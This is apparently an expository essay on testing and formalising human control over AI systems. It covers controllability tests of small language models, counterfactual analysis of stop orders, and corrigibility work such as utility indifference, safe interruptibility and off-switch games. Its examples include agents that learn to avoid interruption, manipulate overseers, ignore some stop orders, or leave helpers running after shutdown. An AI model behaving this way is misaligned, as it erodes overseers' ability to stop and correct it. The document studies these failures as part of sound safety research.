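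Cheng and colleagues use the ordinary definitions of reachability and controllability, loosened for practical testing. A value on a continuous scale counts as reached if the model gets within a tolerance γ of it. Outcomes with a probability below a threshold p don't count. An outcome belongs to the α-controllable set if it is reachable from at least a fraction 1 − α of the starting states. In their example, a conversation can open in four ways, and each of the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 is reachable from three of them. If α is 0.25, these lengths are the controllable set, even though no single opening has to allow all of them.

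### How many samples are enough

A tester can estimate the reachable set for one opening by sending the model m randomly chosen requests and recording the outcomes. An outcome that counts has a probability of at least p each time, so the chance that all m attempts miss it is at most (1 − p)^m. If there are N possible outcomes, the chance of missing at least one that counts is at most N(1 − p)^m. Requiring this to be no more than δ, and requiring at least as many samples as outcomes, gives

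m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)).

With N = 10, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.05, the second term is 103.3, so the tester needs 104 samples. They can then be 95% confident that they have seen every outcome whose probability is at least 5%.

This holds however the model works internally, because the argument requires only that the samples be independent. Cheng and colleagues checked it by asking Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, for texts with different levels of formality. They approximated the true distribution with 10,000 replies and ran the estimate 200 times. The guarantee held with 104 samples, and about 40 would have been enough.

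A threshold of 5% is too high for many safety questions, since it excludes anything that happens in one conversation out of 25. Lowering p to 0.001 raises the requirement from 104 samples to 5,296. Cheng and colleagues use p = 0.001 in an example where a tester wants to know whether prompts can keep a model's toxicity in a certain range, with eight possible outcomes and δ = 0.05. They say that 2,204 samples are enough, but their formula gives 5,073. They seem to have used a base-10 logarithm in the numerator and a natural one in the denominator. With 2,204 samples, the bound guarantees only a 12% chance of finding every outcome at or above the threshold, instead of 95%.

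When requests are chosen at random, an outcome may be missing from the samples because no request can produce it, or because only a rare and cleverly worded request can. Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees apply only to the distribution of inputs the tester chose. A test with ordinary requests therefore can't rule out that an attacker could reach a dangerous outcome with an unusual request.

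Testing controllability takes many more samples, because the tester has to repeat the procedure for different openings. If α is 0.1 and the other error settings are 0.05, the second theorem in *GenCtrl* requires 57 openings. If each of the 57 estimates is 95% reliable, the chance that all of them are right is about 5%, so the tester must make each one much more reliable to have 95% confidence in the final result. For ten possible outcomes, even the most efficient way to do this takes more than 12,000 conversations.

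The procedure then keeps only the outcomes that appeared for every opening it tried. This can wrongly exclude an outcome from the α-controllable set, although Cheng and colleagues say it can't. An outcome that is reachable from 95% of openings belongs to the set when α is 0.1, yet it has only about a 5% chance of appearing for all of 60 randomly chosen openings. A model may therefore be reported as not fully controllable because it failed after just one or two of the openings.

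### What the models could do

Cheng and colleagues tested SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, three language models that are small by current standards, with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They asked the models for even or odd numbers, strings of 1 to 10 characters, sentences with a given average word length, and very short stories with a given level of formality. A separate neural network scored formality from 0 to 1. Another language model wrote the openings, which were unrelated to the tasks.

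In each conversation, the model had up to five turns to produce the requested value. After a wrong answer, an automatic message gave the model the requested value and the value it had produced. The table gives the share of possible outcomes in the estimated controllable set when the first request included five worked examples. The models used greedy decoding, which is equivalent to temperature zero.

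| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | Not all | 100% | 100% |
| Even or odd number | Not all | 100% | Not all |
| String length | Lower than Gemma3-4B | Lower than Gemma3-4B | 80% |
| Average word length | 18% | 7% | 61% |

No model did well on every task, and success on one task poorly predicted success on another. Qwen3-4B could produce any level of formality but hardly any of the average word lengths, and it often produced stock sentences such as "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." Without the worked examples, none of the three models was fully controllable on formality.

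The researchers tested versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, without worked examples, and found that the controllable set for formality grew with model size. But the 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guesses. These results show that a model's ability to write fluently doesn't guarantee that a user can steer it. They don't show how today's largest models would do, and many of the failures might disappear in those models.

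Feedback often led to overshoots. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for a story that was 25.65% formal, its first attempt scored 12.27% and its second scored 25.24%. But when they asked for 96.31%, it scored 99.72% and never got below 99.62% in four more attempts. These scores were within the study's tolerance of 10 percentage points, but the feedback had stopped helping. The model kept making small changes to a sentence that politely told someone to proceed to a designated location, and its last attempt was identical to its second.

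The overseer in the drift example knows that a correction of −3 will lower x by exactly 3, whereas nobody knows how much the feedback "too formal" will change a language model's output. The observations in these conversations were immediate and accurate, so the difficulty was in predicting the effect of the intervention.

The researchers repeated the tests with sampling at a temperature of 0.7. The outcomes were more spread out, especially for even and odd numbers, and followed the requests less closely, but the overall pattern was similar.

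A controllability result is weaker for a sampled model than for one that uses greedy decoding. With greedy decoding, if an outcome is reachable, at least one request produces it every time under the same conditions. With sampling, the threshold p applies to the outcome's probability over both the random choice of request and the model's random draws. Suppose a model ignores the user's request and gives an even or odd number with equal probability. Both outcomes pass a 5% threshold after any opening, so *GenCtrl* would class the model as fully controllable. By Schmid and Lygeros's definition, an even number would not be reachable in a single turn at p = 0.95, because no request raises its probability above 0.5.

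### Reachable but not calibrated

To deal with this, Cheng and colleagues measure calibration separately. A model is calibrated if its output tracks the request. They test whether a higher request tends to give a higher result, how close the relationship is to a straight line, and how large the average error is. The coin-tossing model would do badly on these measures despite its perfect score for controllability.

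The paper's tests of image generators include a real case of this. The models were asked for images with saturation (intensity of colour) levels from 0 to 100%. Two of them, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced every level to within the tolerance. But the correlation between the requested and actual levels was below 0.1, so a user who requested 80% would have had almost no idea what level they would get. The paper's main text says that saturation is not controllable, while its appendix calls these two models theoretically controllable. Both descriptions make sense, but they use different meanings of "controllable".

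FLUX-s was much better at producing a requested number of objects, from 0 to 20. The correlation between the requested and actual numbers was above 0.9, although the typical error was still about 3.5 objects. Users who ask for more apples will usually get more, but they often won't get the exact number they asked for.

Poor calibration is less of a problem if the relationship between request and result is stable. If a dial always gives 80% when set to 20, a user can write down what each setting does and work from that list. Such a list won't help if the result is mostly chance. The user can still generate many images and keep the one they want, just as five attempts with the coin-tossing model have a 97% chance of producing at least one even number. This only works for outputs that people can inspect and throw away. An agent that sends a payment to the wrong account has already acted before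 anyone can reject the result.

High average accuracy can also hide a lack of controllability. SmolLM3-3B nearly always gave an even or odd number as requested, but it did not count as controllable in the test because its performance depended on how the conversation had opened. That might not matter to an overseer who can choose the opening, but one who has to take over a conversation or task halfway through can't choose the starting state, and so can't rely on the average accuracy.

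All of these tests take the user's request as given and measure only how well the model meets it. They don't test whether a system resists correction or manipulates the person steering it. A model that persuaded a user to ask for a casual letter instead of a formal one, and then wrote a casual letter, would get a perfect score.

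## What difference an instruction makes

A machine that stops after a stop order might have stopped anyway. An overseer has control through the order only if the machine would have done something else had the order been different or never come. This is easy to check in a deterministic machine but hard to establish in a random one.

### With and without the order

For a deterministic system, the overseer can compare two runs that start in the same state, receive the same inputs and differ only in the instruction. Agent B stops in one run and keeps working in the other, so its stopping depends on the instruction. Agent A does the same thing in both. The comparison also works for agent D if both runs use the same seed. If the seeds differ, the overseer can't tell whether the seed or the instruction made the difference.

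For a stochastic system, a single pair of runs proves little, so the overseer has to compare two probabilities instead:

P(stop | do(told)) and P(stop | do(not told)).

The first is the obedience probability, which Carey and Everitt require to be 1. It can't show by itself whether stopping depends on the order. A machine with a flat battery is stationary whether or not anyone orders it to stop, so both probabilities are 1 and the order makes no difference. If agent C never stops without being told, its probabilities are 0.99 and 0, so the order raises the probability of stopping by 0.99.

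When a system is partly predictable, both probabilities should be conditional on facts that the overseer knows before giving the order and that the order can't change. Suppose an agent responds differently when its server is busy, which is half the time.

| Server | Chance of stopping if told | Chance of stopping if not told | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1.0 | 0.3 | +0.7 |
| Busy | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
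| Unknown to the overseer | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 |

An overseer who wants the agent to stop but can't see the server's load should give the order. One who can see the load should give the order only when the server is quiet, because at busy times the order makes a halt less likely. The machine is the same in both cases, but the second overseer has more control over it. Agent D is an extreme example, since both of its probabilities become 0 or 1 for someone who knows the seed.

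### What would have happened in this run

Suppose the overseer knows only the bottom row of the table. They tell the agent to stop, and it stops. They may well want to know whether it stopped because of the instruction.

Each run must be one of four types. The agent would stop either way (with probability a), stop only if told (b), stop only if not told (c), or carry on either way (d). The known probabilities give two equations:

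a + b = 0.6 and a + c = 0.4.

Subtracting one from the other gives b − c = 0.2. Since c can't be negative, b is at least 0.2. And since a can't be negative, b is at most 0.6. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general rule. If the agent stops with probability p when told and q when not told, then

max(0, p − q) ≤ b ≤ min(p, 1 − q).

They also show that nobody can tighten these bounds without further assumptions or data.

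The value of b depends on the coupling, an assumption about which random draws the two alternative runs share. Three simple programs show how much this matters. Each stops in 60% of runs when told to and in 40% when not told to.

The first program draws a random number between 0 and 1. It stops if the number is below 0.6 when it has been told to stop, or below 0.4 when it hasn't. The second program makes one draw to decide what to do if told to stop and a separate draw to decide what to do if not told. The third makes a single draw and stops if the number is below 0.6 when it has been told to stop, or above 0.6 when it hasn't.

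| Type of run | One draw, two thresholds | Separate draws | One draw, opposite ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops either way | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Stops only if told | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Stops only if not told | 0 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Carries on either way | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0 |

In the first program, the order to stop never backfires. In the third, it backfires in 40% of runs, meaning the agent carries on when told to stop but would have stopped if left alone. A tester who sees only the agent's behaviour can't distinguish the programs, even with a million runs, because each run shows what the agent does either with the order or without it, but not both.

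If the overseer gave the order at random and the agent stopped, the chance that it would have carried on without the order is b/0.6, which can be anywhere from 1/3 to 1. After an accident in which the overseer stayed silent and the agent carried on, the chance that an order would have stopped the agent has the same range. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible when exposure to something more than doubled the risk of harm. By the same rule, an order that more than doubles the chance of stopping was probably necessary for any stop that follows it, whatever the coupling. Here the order raises the chance by a factor of only 1.5, which is below that threshold.

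Dawid and Senn (2023) point out in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* that the problem disappears when one of the two outcomes is certain. If the agent always stops when told, b is exactly 1 − q. If agent C never stops unasked, b is exactly 0.99. Even if an agent stops with probability 0.99 when told and 0.01 when not, b must be between 0.98 and 0.99. The coupling therefore matters most for systems over which the overseer already has weak control.

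More information also narrows the range. For the agent with the variable server load, b is exactly 0.7 when the server is quiet and between 0 and 0.2 when it is busy. The average is therefore between 0.35 and 0.45, a much narrower range than 0.2 to 0.6. This narrower range holds even for runs in which nobody knows the load.

### Whether anyone needs to know

Dawid and Senn think decision-makers should ignore single-run questions. They are arguing against Judea Pearl and his colleagues, who want doctors to consider how many patients a treatment would help and how many it would harm, counting patients as harmed if they would recover only without it. In Dawid and Senn's example, a treatment raises the recovery rate from 21% to 49%. Depending on the coupling, it could harm between 0% and 21% of patients, but more patients still recover if doctors treat everyone than if they withhold the treatment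 for fear of this harm. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) goes further and argues that, given the same information, the two approaches always agree on whether a treatment is harmful.

This is convincing for an overseer deciding whether to give an order. If only the halt matters, 0.6 is better than 0.4, whichever runs would have halted anyway. But people who investigate accidents or assign blame are asking about a run that has already happened. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, note that a malpractice case requires showing that the injury would not have occurred without the doctor's mistake.

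Dawid and Senn also doubt that such questions have answers. They think it makes sense to speak of what would have happened to a particular patient only if the universe is completely deterministic, and perhaps not even then. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, proposes a compromise. He accepts that some systems are fundamentally random, but argues that the probabilities still make sense if a model includes every cause of the outcome. The outcome with the order and the outcome without it are then independent, because no other cause remains that could link them. In the example, this gives b = 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

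Beckers suggests that this applies to computer programs, including AI systems, because people built them and can know all the causes, but that does not settle the matter for the three programs above. The first and third each use a single random number, which is a cause of the stop, so a complete model has to include it. In that model, the code determines what the program would have done with the same number, and b is 0.2 or 0.6 instead of 0.36.

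### Reusing a language model's noise

A language model's token probabilities don't determine which token the software would have picked if the text had been slightly different. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, independently addressed this problem with a method that Oberst and Sontag had developed for reviewing medical decisions.

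For each token i, the software draws a separate noise value Uᵢ from the Gumbel distribution, for which P(U ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x)). It then picks the token with the largest value of

log pᵢ + Uᵢ.

This selects each token with its exact probability, pᵢ, but all the randomness is now in the noise. To find out what the model would have written if one word had been different, a researcher changes the word, has the model recalculate the probabilities for the next token, and adds the same noise as before.

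Restarting the program with the same seed matches the random draws to the wrong tokens, because the new run starts from a longer piece of text. Chatzi and colleagues therefore save the state of the random generator at every token. Ravfogel and colleagues work backwards from a finished text, drawing noise values at random from those that would have produced it. This works even if nobody saved the noise, but it gives a range of possible alternatives instead of a single one.

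Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve and had the model continue from there. With fresh noise, the story diverged after a few words. When they reused the original noise, the story stayed the same for a while but ended differently, with Maeve reunited with her lost love instead of alone and full of regret like Lyra. They also changed single tokens in the answers to 2,000 ordinary questions, using Llama and another model of similar size. On average, reusing the noise gave text closer to the original than fresh noise did. Ravfogel and colleagues used their method to study edits to a model's internals, and found that edits aimed at gender also changed unrelated text.

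In the stop example, with only two options, the agent stops if U(stop) − U(carry on) is greater than log((1 − p)/p). This threshold is −0.405 when the agent is told to stop and +0.405 when it isn't. The order changes what the agent does only when this difference in noise falls between the two thresholds, which has probability 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The Gumbel method therefore always gives the bottom of the range, where the order never makes the agent carry on when it would otherwise have stopped.

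Oberst and Sontag justify the method by a property they call counterfactual stability. Suppose a system produced one outcome, and a change would multiply that outcome's probability by at least as much as a rival's. Under stability, the rival can't be what would have happened instead. In one of their examples, four outcomes have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and an intervention changes these to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Stability rules out one valid way of drawing the outcomes, which implies that a run that gave the second outcome would have given the third, even though the third has become less likely and the second has not.

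Stability doesn't rule out everything that it should. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, describe a treatment that changes the chances of a bad, better or best result from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Doctors might know that the treatment never makes anyone worse off, but stability allows that a patient who had the "better" result without treatment would have had the bad one with it. Haugh and Singal also show that other methods satisfy stability, and they prefer to calculate bounds over all possible couplings.

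*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) identifies a further problem for language-model agents, which is that the Gumbel method always raises the probability of the token the model actually produced. If an agent chose option 1 from a menu and the alternative run lists the options in a different order, the method favours the token "1" over the action it originally stood for. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates variants of student essays, uses the recovered noise to control how closely a variant resembles the original. This is useful for editing text, but it shows how much the resemblance depends on the user's choice.

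Oberst and Sontag say that assumptions of this kind "cannot be tested by data". Ravfogel and colleagues agree that two models can make the same predictions under every intervention and still differ on what would have happened in a particular run. They adopt Gumbel noise partly because it follows from a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. They describe this reason as an appeal to precedent.

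An operator can do better by reading the sampler's code. If the software adds Gumbel noise and the operator has kept it, a replay shows what that program would have done. If the software samples in some other way, a Gumbel replay describes a different program with the same output frequencies. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026), a single-author draft dated 9 September, shows how large the gap between two methods can be. One common sampling method lays the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line and picks the token where a single random number lands. Mahale reused that number for pairs of artificial distributions that overlapped by 82%. The best possible coupling would pick the same token 82% of the time, but reusing the number did so only 0.4% to 63% of the time, with the lowest figure for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

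The choice of coupling can also affect comparisons between models. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) evaluated models both with shared noise and with separate sampling. On ordinary benchmarks, both methods led to the same conclusions, but sharing noise required up to 75% fewer samples. When a judge picked the better answer from each pair, however, the two methods gave different win rates. Win rates depend on how the two models' answers are paired, while a model's average score depends only on its own answers.

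### An artificial chain of four steps

An instruction to an AI agent often passes through several steps before anything happens, and each step may involve its own random draw. Mahale's draft examines a chain of four steps, each of which outputs 0 or 1. The first and third steps flip coins that have no effect on anything. The second, which stands for retrieving a document, also flips a coin. The fourth is a tool call that copies the retrieval's output with probability 0.9 and otherwise outputs the opposite. The final result is the average of the retrieval and tool call outputs.

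In the run Mahale examines, the retrieval and the tool call both gave 1, so the result was 1. Mahale measures a step's effect by redrawing the step and seeing how much the average result changes. The later steps can use either fresh noise or the noise from the original run.

| Step | Effect with fresh noise | Effect with shared noise |
|---|---|---|
| First idle step | −0.50 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
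| Second idle step | −0.05 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh noise, redrawing the first idle step also flips the retrieval's coin again, which lowers the average result to 0.5. The idle step therefore appears to matter as much as the retrieval that decided the outcome. Mahale proves that the two get the same score in every run of this chain. With shared noise, their scores differ, because redrawing the idle step leaves the retrieval's coin unchanged.

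With shared noise, however, a score of zero doesn't prove that a step had no influence. In about one run in ten, the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval, so one is 1, the other is 0, and the result is 0.5. Changing the retrieval under the same noise also reverses the tool call, so the result stays at 0.5. The retrieval therefore scores exactly zero, even though redrawing it while holding the tool call fixed would change the average result by 0.25.

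The exact cancellation happens only because the retrieval and the tool call have equal weight in the result. Mahale chose this as a worst case and found no exact zeros with other weights. Nobody has tested the measures on a real agent, where a replay would also need batch-invariant kernels and a record of the original noise. The EU AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, starts in December 2027. The draft argues that the Act sets no minimum content for most of these logs. If so, an operator could comply without keeping what an investigator would need.

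Redrawing also fails completely when a step is deterministic, because it gives the same action every time, so the effect is always zero. To find out whether a deterministic agent responds to orders, an overseer has to give it a different order, because rerunning the process that produced the original order may change nothing.

### Control in a deterministic world

Supposing that the overseer gives a different order assumes that they could do so. If the whole world is deterministic, the overseer's choice of order was settled before they were born. Philosophers have long argued about whether anyone controls anything in such a world. They are mostly interested in moral responsibility, but parts of the debate apply to controlling a machine.

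In *Elbow Room* (1984), Daniel Dennett says that a controller controls a system if it can drive the system into whichever of the system's normal states the controller wants. This is close to controllability, except that it mentions what the controller wants. By this definition, agent B's overseer controls whether agent B runs or stops, but not what it does while running.

The word "can" still has meaning in a deterministic world, even if A could only ever have wanted one thing, because the definition concerns how B would respond if A wanted something else. Engineers can check this by giving different orders on different days. A deterministic link between the order and the response helps the overseer by making the response reliable.

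Dennett also denies that the past controls people just because it determines what they do. Control requires feedback, and no information about how things turned out can reach the past. The same reasoning applies to the programmer who wrote agent A's lookup table and then left. They determined how the agent responds to everything it observes, but if they can't see or change what it is doing now, they no longer control it.

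John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish two kinds of control in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Their example is a learner driving a car with dual controls. She steers right, and the car goes right. If she had tried to go left, her instructor would have taken over and made the car go right anyway. The learner has guidance control, because the car is following her steering, but she lacks regulative control, the power to make it go either way.

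The example builds on Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), in which a man called Black wants Jones to do something and will step in if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never has to act. Frankfurt concludes that Jones can be responsible for what he did even though he couldn't have done otherwise.

An overseer can be in the position of Jones. Suppose they order a machine to stop and it obeys, but a timer would have halted it at that moment anyway. The order caused the halt, yet the probability of halting was 1 with or without it, so comparing the two probabilities shows no dependence. That result is correct for regulative control, because the overseer could not have kept the machine running, so the case is not a counterexample to treating control as dependence. To find out what caused the halt,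 an investigator needs to look inside the machine and see which signal arrived first. A person who approves an AI system's decisions is in the same position as the overseer if the system would carry them out regardless.

An overseer can also be in Black's position, with an override that cuts the power if the machine ignores an order. If the machine always obeys, the override never fires, and the logs contain no trace of it. The overseer still has regulative control over whether the machine runs, and would keep it if the machine stopped obeying. But the logs would look the same if the override were broken, so someone has to test it.

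In 1995 David Widerker raised a difficulty for Frankfurt's example that matters for the design of overrides. Black needs some sign of what Jones is about to decide. If the sign is completely reliable, Jones's decision already seems to be determined, and otherwise Jones might still decide differently from what the sign indicated. Likewise, an override with agent D's seed could predict that D will fail to stop and act in advance, but nothing could reliably predict such a failure in agent C. Alfred Mele and David Robb answered in 1998 with an example that needs no sign, in which a separate process will produce the decision at a set time unless Jones has already made it himself. Engineers can build the equivalent with a timer that starts at every stop order and cuts the power after one second unless the machine has already halted. This works equally well on C and D, as long as a second's delay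 is harmless and the machine can't interfere with the timer.

### Control and luck

Chance might rule out control even if determinism doesn't. In *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000), Peter van Inwagen imagines God repeatedly rewinding the world to the moment before a woman decides whether to lie. If her decision is undetermined, she will lie in some replays and tell the truth in others, and nothing about her will explain the difference. Van Inwagen argues that the outcome then seems to be a matter of chance. The same objection applies to the overseer's control of Agent C. If the world were rewound to just before a stop order, C would stop in 99% of the replays and ignore the order in the rest, even though the overseer did the same thing each time.

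Robert Kane replied to objections of this kind in *Responsibility, Luck, and Chance* (1999) with the example of a man who slams his arm down on a glass table, intending to break it. Whether the blow is hard enough depends on undetermined events in his nerves. If the table breaks, he can't excuse himself by saying that it might not have. Likewise, when C stops after an order, the overseer has succeeded in stopping it, even though they might have failed.

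This reply is stronger the more the order raises the probability of stopping. If C never stops unasked, then every time it stops after an order, it stopped because of the order. But if an agent stops with probability 0.6 when ordered to and 0.4 when not, as many as two-thirds of its stops after an order might have happened anyway, so its overseer could often be wrong to credit the order.

Kane's reply also doesn't help with the failures. The overseer controls how often C stops but not which orders it ignores, and a 99% rate is little reassurance if one ignored order would be a disaster. Fischer and Ravizza set a lower standard for guidance control. A person's decision-making has to recognise reasons in a regular pattern, but it need only act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in one possible situation, because they think this shows a general capacity to do so. That standard may be enough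 to blame someone for what they did, but it is far too weak for a stop button, because the fact that agent D obeys with most seeds does not make it obey with the others.

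## How shutdown and corrigibility specifications treat probability

Formal specifications of shutdown usually require a stop order to work in every possible situation. They still have to allow for chance, which can affect whether the overseer gives the order, what the overseer and the machine know, and how closely a trained machine follows its design.

### Compensating an agent for being stopped

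An agent that scores points for a task usually does better if nobody stops it. Suppose it expects 10 points if it finishes and none if its overseer stops it. With a 30% chance of a stop order, it expects 7 points. If it could persuade the overseer never to give the order, it would expect 10.

Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010 to remove this incentive, and Soares and colleagues later analysed it. The agent has one utility function for its task and another for shutting down. When the overseer gives a stop order, the agent also receives a compensatory reward of

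E[R_task | no order] − E[R_stop | order].

In the example, the compensation is 10 points. The agent now expects 10 points whatever the chance of an order, so it gains nothing by changing that chance.

Carey and Everitt point out that such an agent plans as if the shutdown order will never come, so it has no reason to prevent the order or prepare for it. It might neglect equipment that is useful only for shutting down, or create helper programs that keep running after it stops.

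Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, fixes this by using interventions. The agent maximises

E[R_task | do(no order)] + E[R_stop | do(order)].

Both situations now have a fixed weight, no matter how the agent influences its overseer. The agent still gains nothing by preventing a shutdown order, but it has to be ready for one. In Carey and Everitt's version, R_stop is 0 if the agent shuts down and −k if it doesn't.

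A large enough penalty k provably makes the agent fully obedient, as long as an obedient policy exists and the agent meets some further conditions. The rarer the disobedience, the larger k must be to rule it out. To rule out a policy that ignores one order in 100, the proof sets k at more than 200 times the best score the agent can expect from its task. For one order in a million, the multiple is 2 million. A single finite k is enough for all policies only because the model contains a finite number of deterministic policies, so there is a smallest rate of disobedience above zero.

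Real training rarely finds the best possible policy. If an agent ignores a fraction ε of orders and is otherwise perfect, it loses only kε points. With k = 1,000, an agent within one point of the best score could still ignore one order in a thousand.

Even a perfectly obedient agent can be unsafe. Carey and Everitt describe an overseer who prefers shutdown half the time but may fail to ask for it if the agent manipulates them. Under both kinds of indifference, the agent manipulates the overseer and then obeys every order it gets. The overseer's expected utility is −1/4, lower than if the agent had shut down.

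### Interrupting an agent while it learns

Agents that learn by trial and error can learn to avoid interruptions even if nobody designed them to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, a human has to stop the robot and bring it in. The robot loses rewards each time, so it may learn to stay indoors even in dry weather.

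An agent is called safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns. It should end up behaving as though nobody would ever interrupt it. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) explain in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* that the key is to treat an interruption as internal to the agent instead of as something the environment does to it.

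Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is already safely interruptible. It estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will choose the best action next, even if a human then forces it to do something else. Sarsa, a similar method, learns from whichever action actually came next, so interruptions distort its estimates, but a small change corrects this. Orseau and Armstrong also prove that an ideal agent that can learn any computable deterministic environment can be made safely interruptible, although no real computer could run such an agent.

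In Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, an interruption takes effect with a probability that can rise towards 1 as the agent learns. The scheme lets some interruptions fail because, if humans always stopped the robot at the door, it would never find out what the outdoor work was worth. The probability can therefore be lower while the agent is still learning, which is a problem if an early mistake could be disastrous.

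### Deferring to someone who makes mistakes

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) looks for conditions in which a robot that is trying to help a human would choose to leave its off switch alone, without being required to obey. The robot is considering an action and is unsure whether the human wants it. It can act immediately and bypass the switch, turn itself off, or wait and let the human decide.

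Suppose the action is worth either +1 or −1 to the human, and the robot is 90% sure it is worth +1. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the human never makes mistakes, waiting has an expected value of 0.9, because the human will block the action when it is harmful.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice at random with probability e. Waiting is then worth

0.9(1 − e) − 0.1e = 0.9 − e.

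When the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot should wait for a human's decision only if the human is wrong less often than the robot would be. A robot that is 90% sure its action is good should wait only if the human errs less than 10% of the time. If the robot is 99% sure, it should not wait for a human who errs 2% of the time. The threshold also depends on how much harm a bad action would do. If a good action is worth 1 and a harmful one is worth −9 instead of −1, a robot that is 90% sure should wait for any human who is right more than half the time.

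A small change in the human's reliability can therefore reverse the robot's behavior. If the human's error rate is 9%, the robot waits and its obedience probability is 1, but at 11% it acts before the human can respond and its obedience probability is 0. This may be the best policy if the robot's 90% estimate is accurate, but it is dangerous if the robot is wrongly confident. Carey and Everitt list less rational humans and inaccurate prior beliefs as reasons such agents may ignore instructions.

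### When each side knows something different

Even a human who never makes mistakes may not know everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI assistant helps a human delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. The payoff is 0 if nobody runs the code, and otherwise it is as follows:

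| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and block it on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code immediately and waits only for modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the only optimal arrangement, even though both players are rational and want the same thing.

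The human can't stop legacy code, so the assistant's obedience probability across the two types is 0.5. The only randomness in this example is in which system and code the players have. Garber and colleagues assume that both players use deterministic policies and prove that this doesn't lower the best achievable payoff. A randomised policy's payoff is an average of the payoffs of the deterministic policies it mixes, so it can't exceed the best of them.

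If the human knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always wait without reducing the payoff. But giving the human more information can also make the assistant wait less often. A second version of the game has three operating systems and two types of code. When the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the best assistant always waits, and the average payoff is 1. When the human sees the whole number, the best assistant waits for only one type of code. The average payoff rises to 4/3, but the obedience probability falls from 1 to 0.5.

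Communication can solve the problem. If the assistant in the first game tells the human which type of code it has, the human can approve only the two good combinations, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant able to pass on everything it observes can always wait. Limited communication is less reliable. In some games they construct, adding one possible message changes the assistant's best strategy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

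These results assume that asking the human has no drawbacks and that the game lasts only one round. Deference would probably be harder to sustain if the assistant had to wait for a busy human. Shared goals don't guarantee a working off switch, since the assistant in these games disobeys because obeying would give the human a worse result on average.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt start from the properties the agent should have, instead of from a game that might produce them. Their causal model has five main variables in a chain:

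D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U.

D₁ is the agent's first decision, which may influence the human's request, H. The agent makes its second decision, D₂, after the request. S records whether the agent and any helpers have shut down, and U is the resulting utility for the human. Each variable that isn't a decision is a fixed function of earlier variables and a noise term. The noise terms are independent of each other and contain all of the model's randomness.

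Carey and Everitt assume that the agent's policy is deterministic, saying that random policies are possible but would complicate the analysis unnecessarily. Their definition of obedience can still handle agent C, which ignores 1% of stop orders. For example, C can always decide to stop, with noise between its decision D₂ and the shutdown outcome S preventing shutdown 1% of the time. The probability of obedience is then 0.99. Separating D₂ from S also covers an agent that sincerely tries to stop but has already created helpers that won't stop.

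An agent has shutdown instructability if it meets three conditions:

- It is obedient, meaning that P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
- It ensures that the human is vigilant. With probability 1, the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, letting the agent continue has a lower expected utility than stopping it.
- It is cautious, meaning that the expected utility of shutting it down is at least 0, where 0 is a neutral outcome for the human.

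The caution requirement rules out an agent that makes itself so indispensable that stopping it would be a disaster. Even a vigilant human would have no reason to ask such an agent to stop.

The three conditions guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least 0. When stopping is better, a vigilant human asks the agent to stop, and an obedient agent does. In every other situation, letting the agent continue is at least as good as stopping it. Averaged over all situations, the human's utility is therefore at least as high as if the agent always shut down, and caution means that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least 0.

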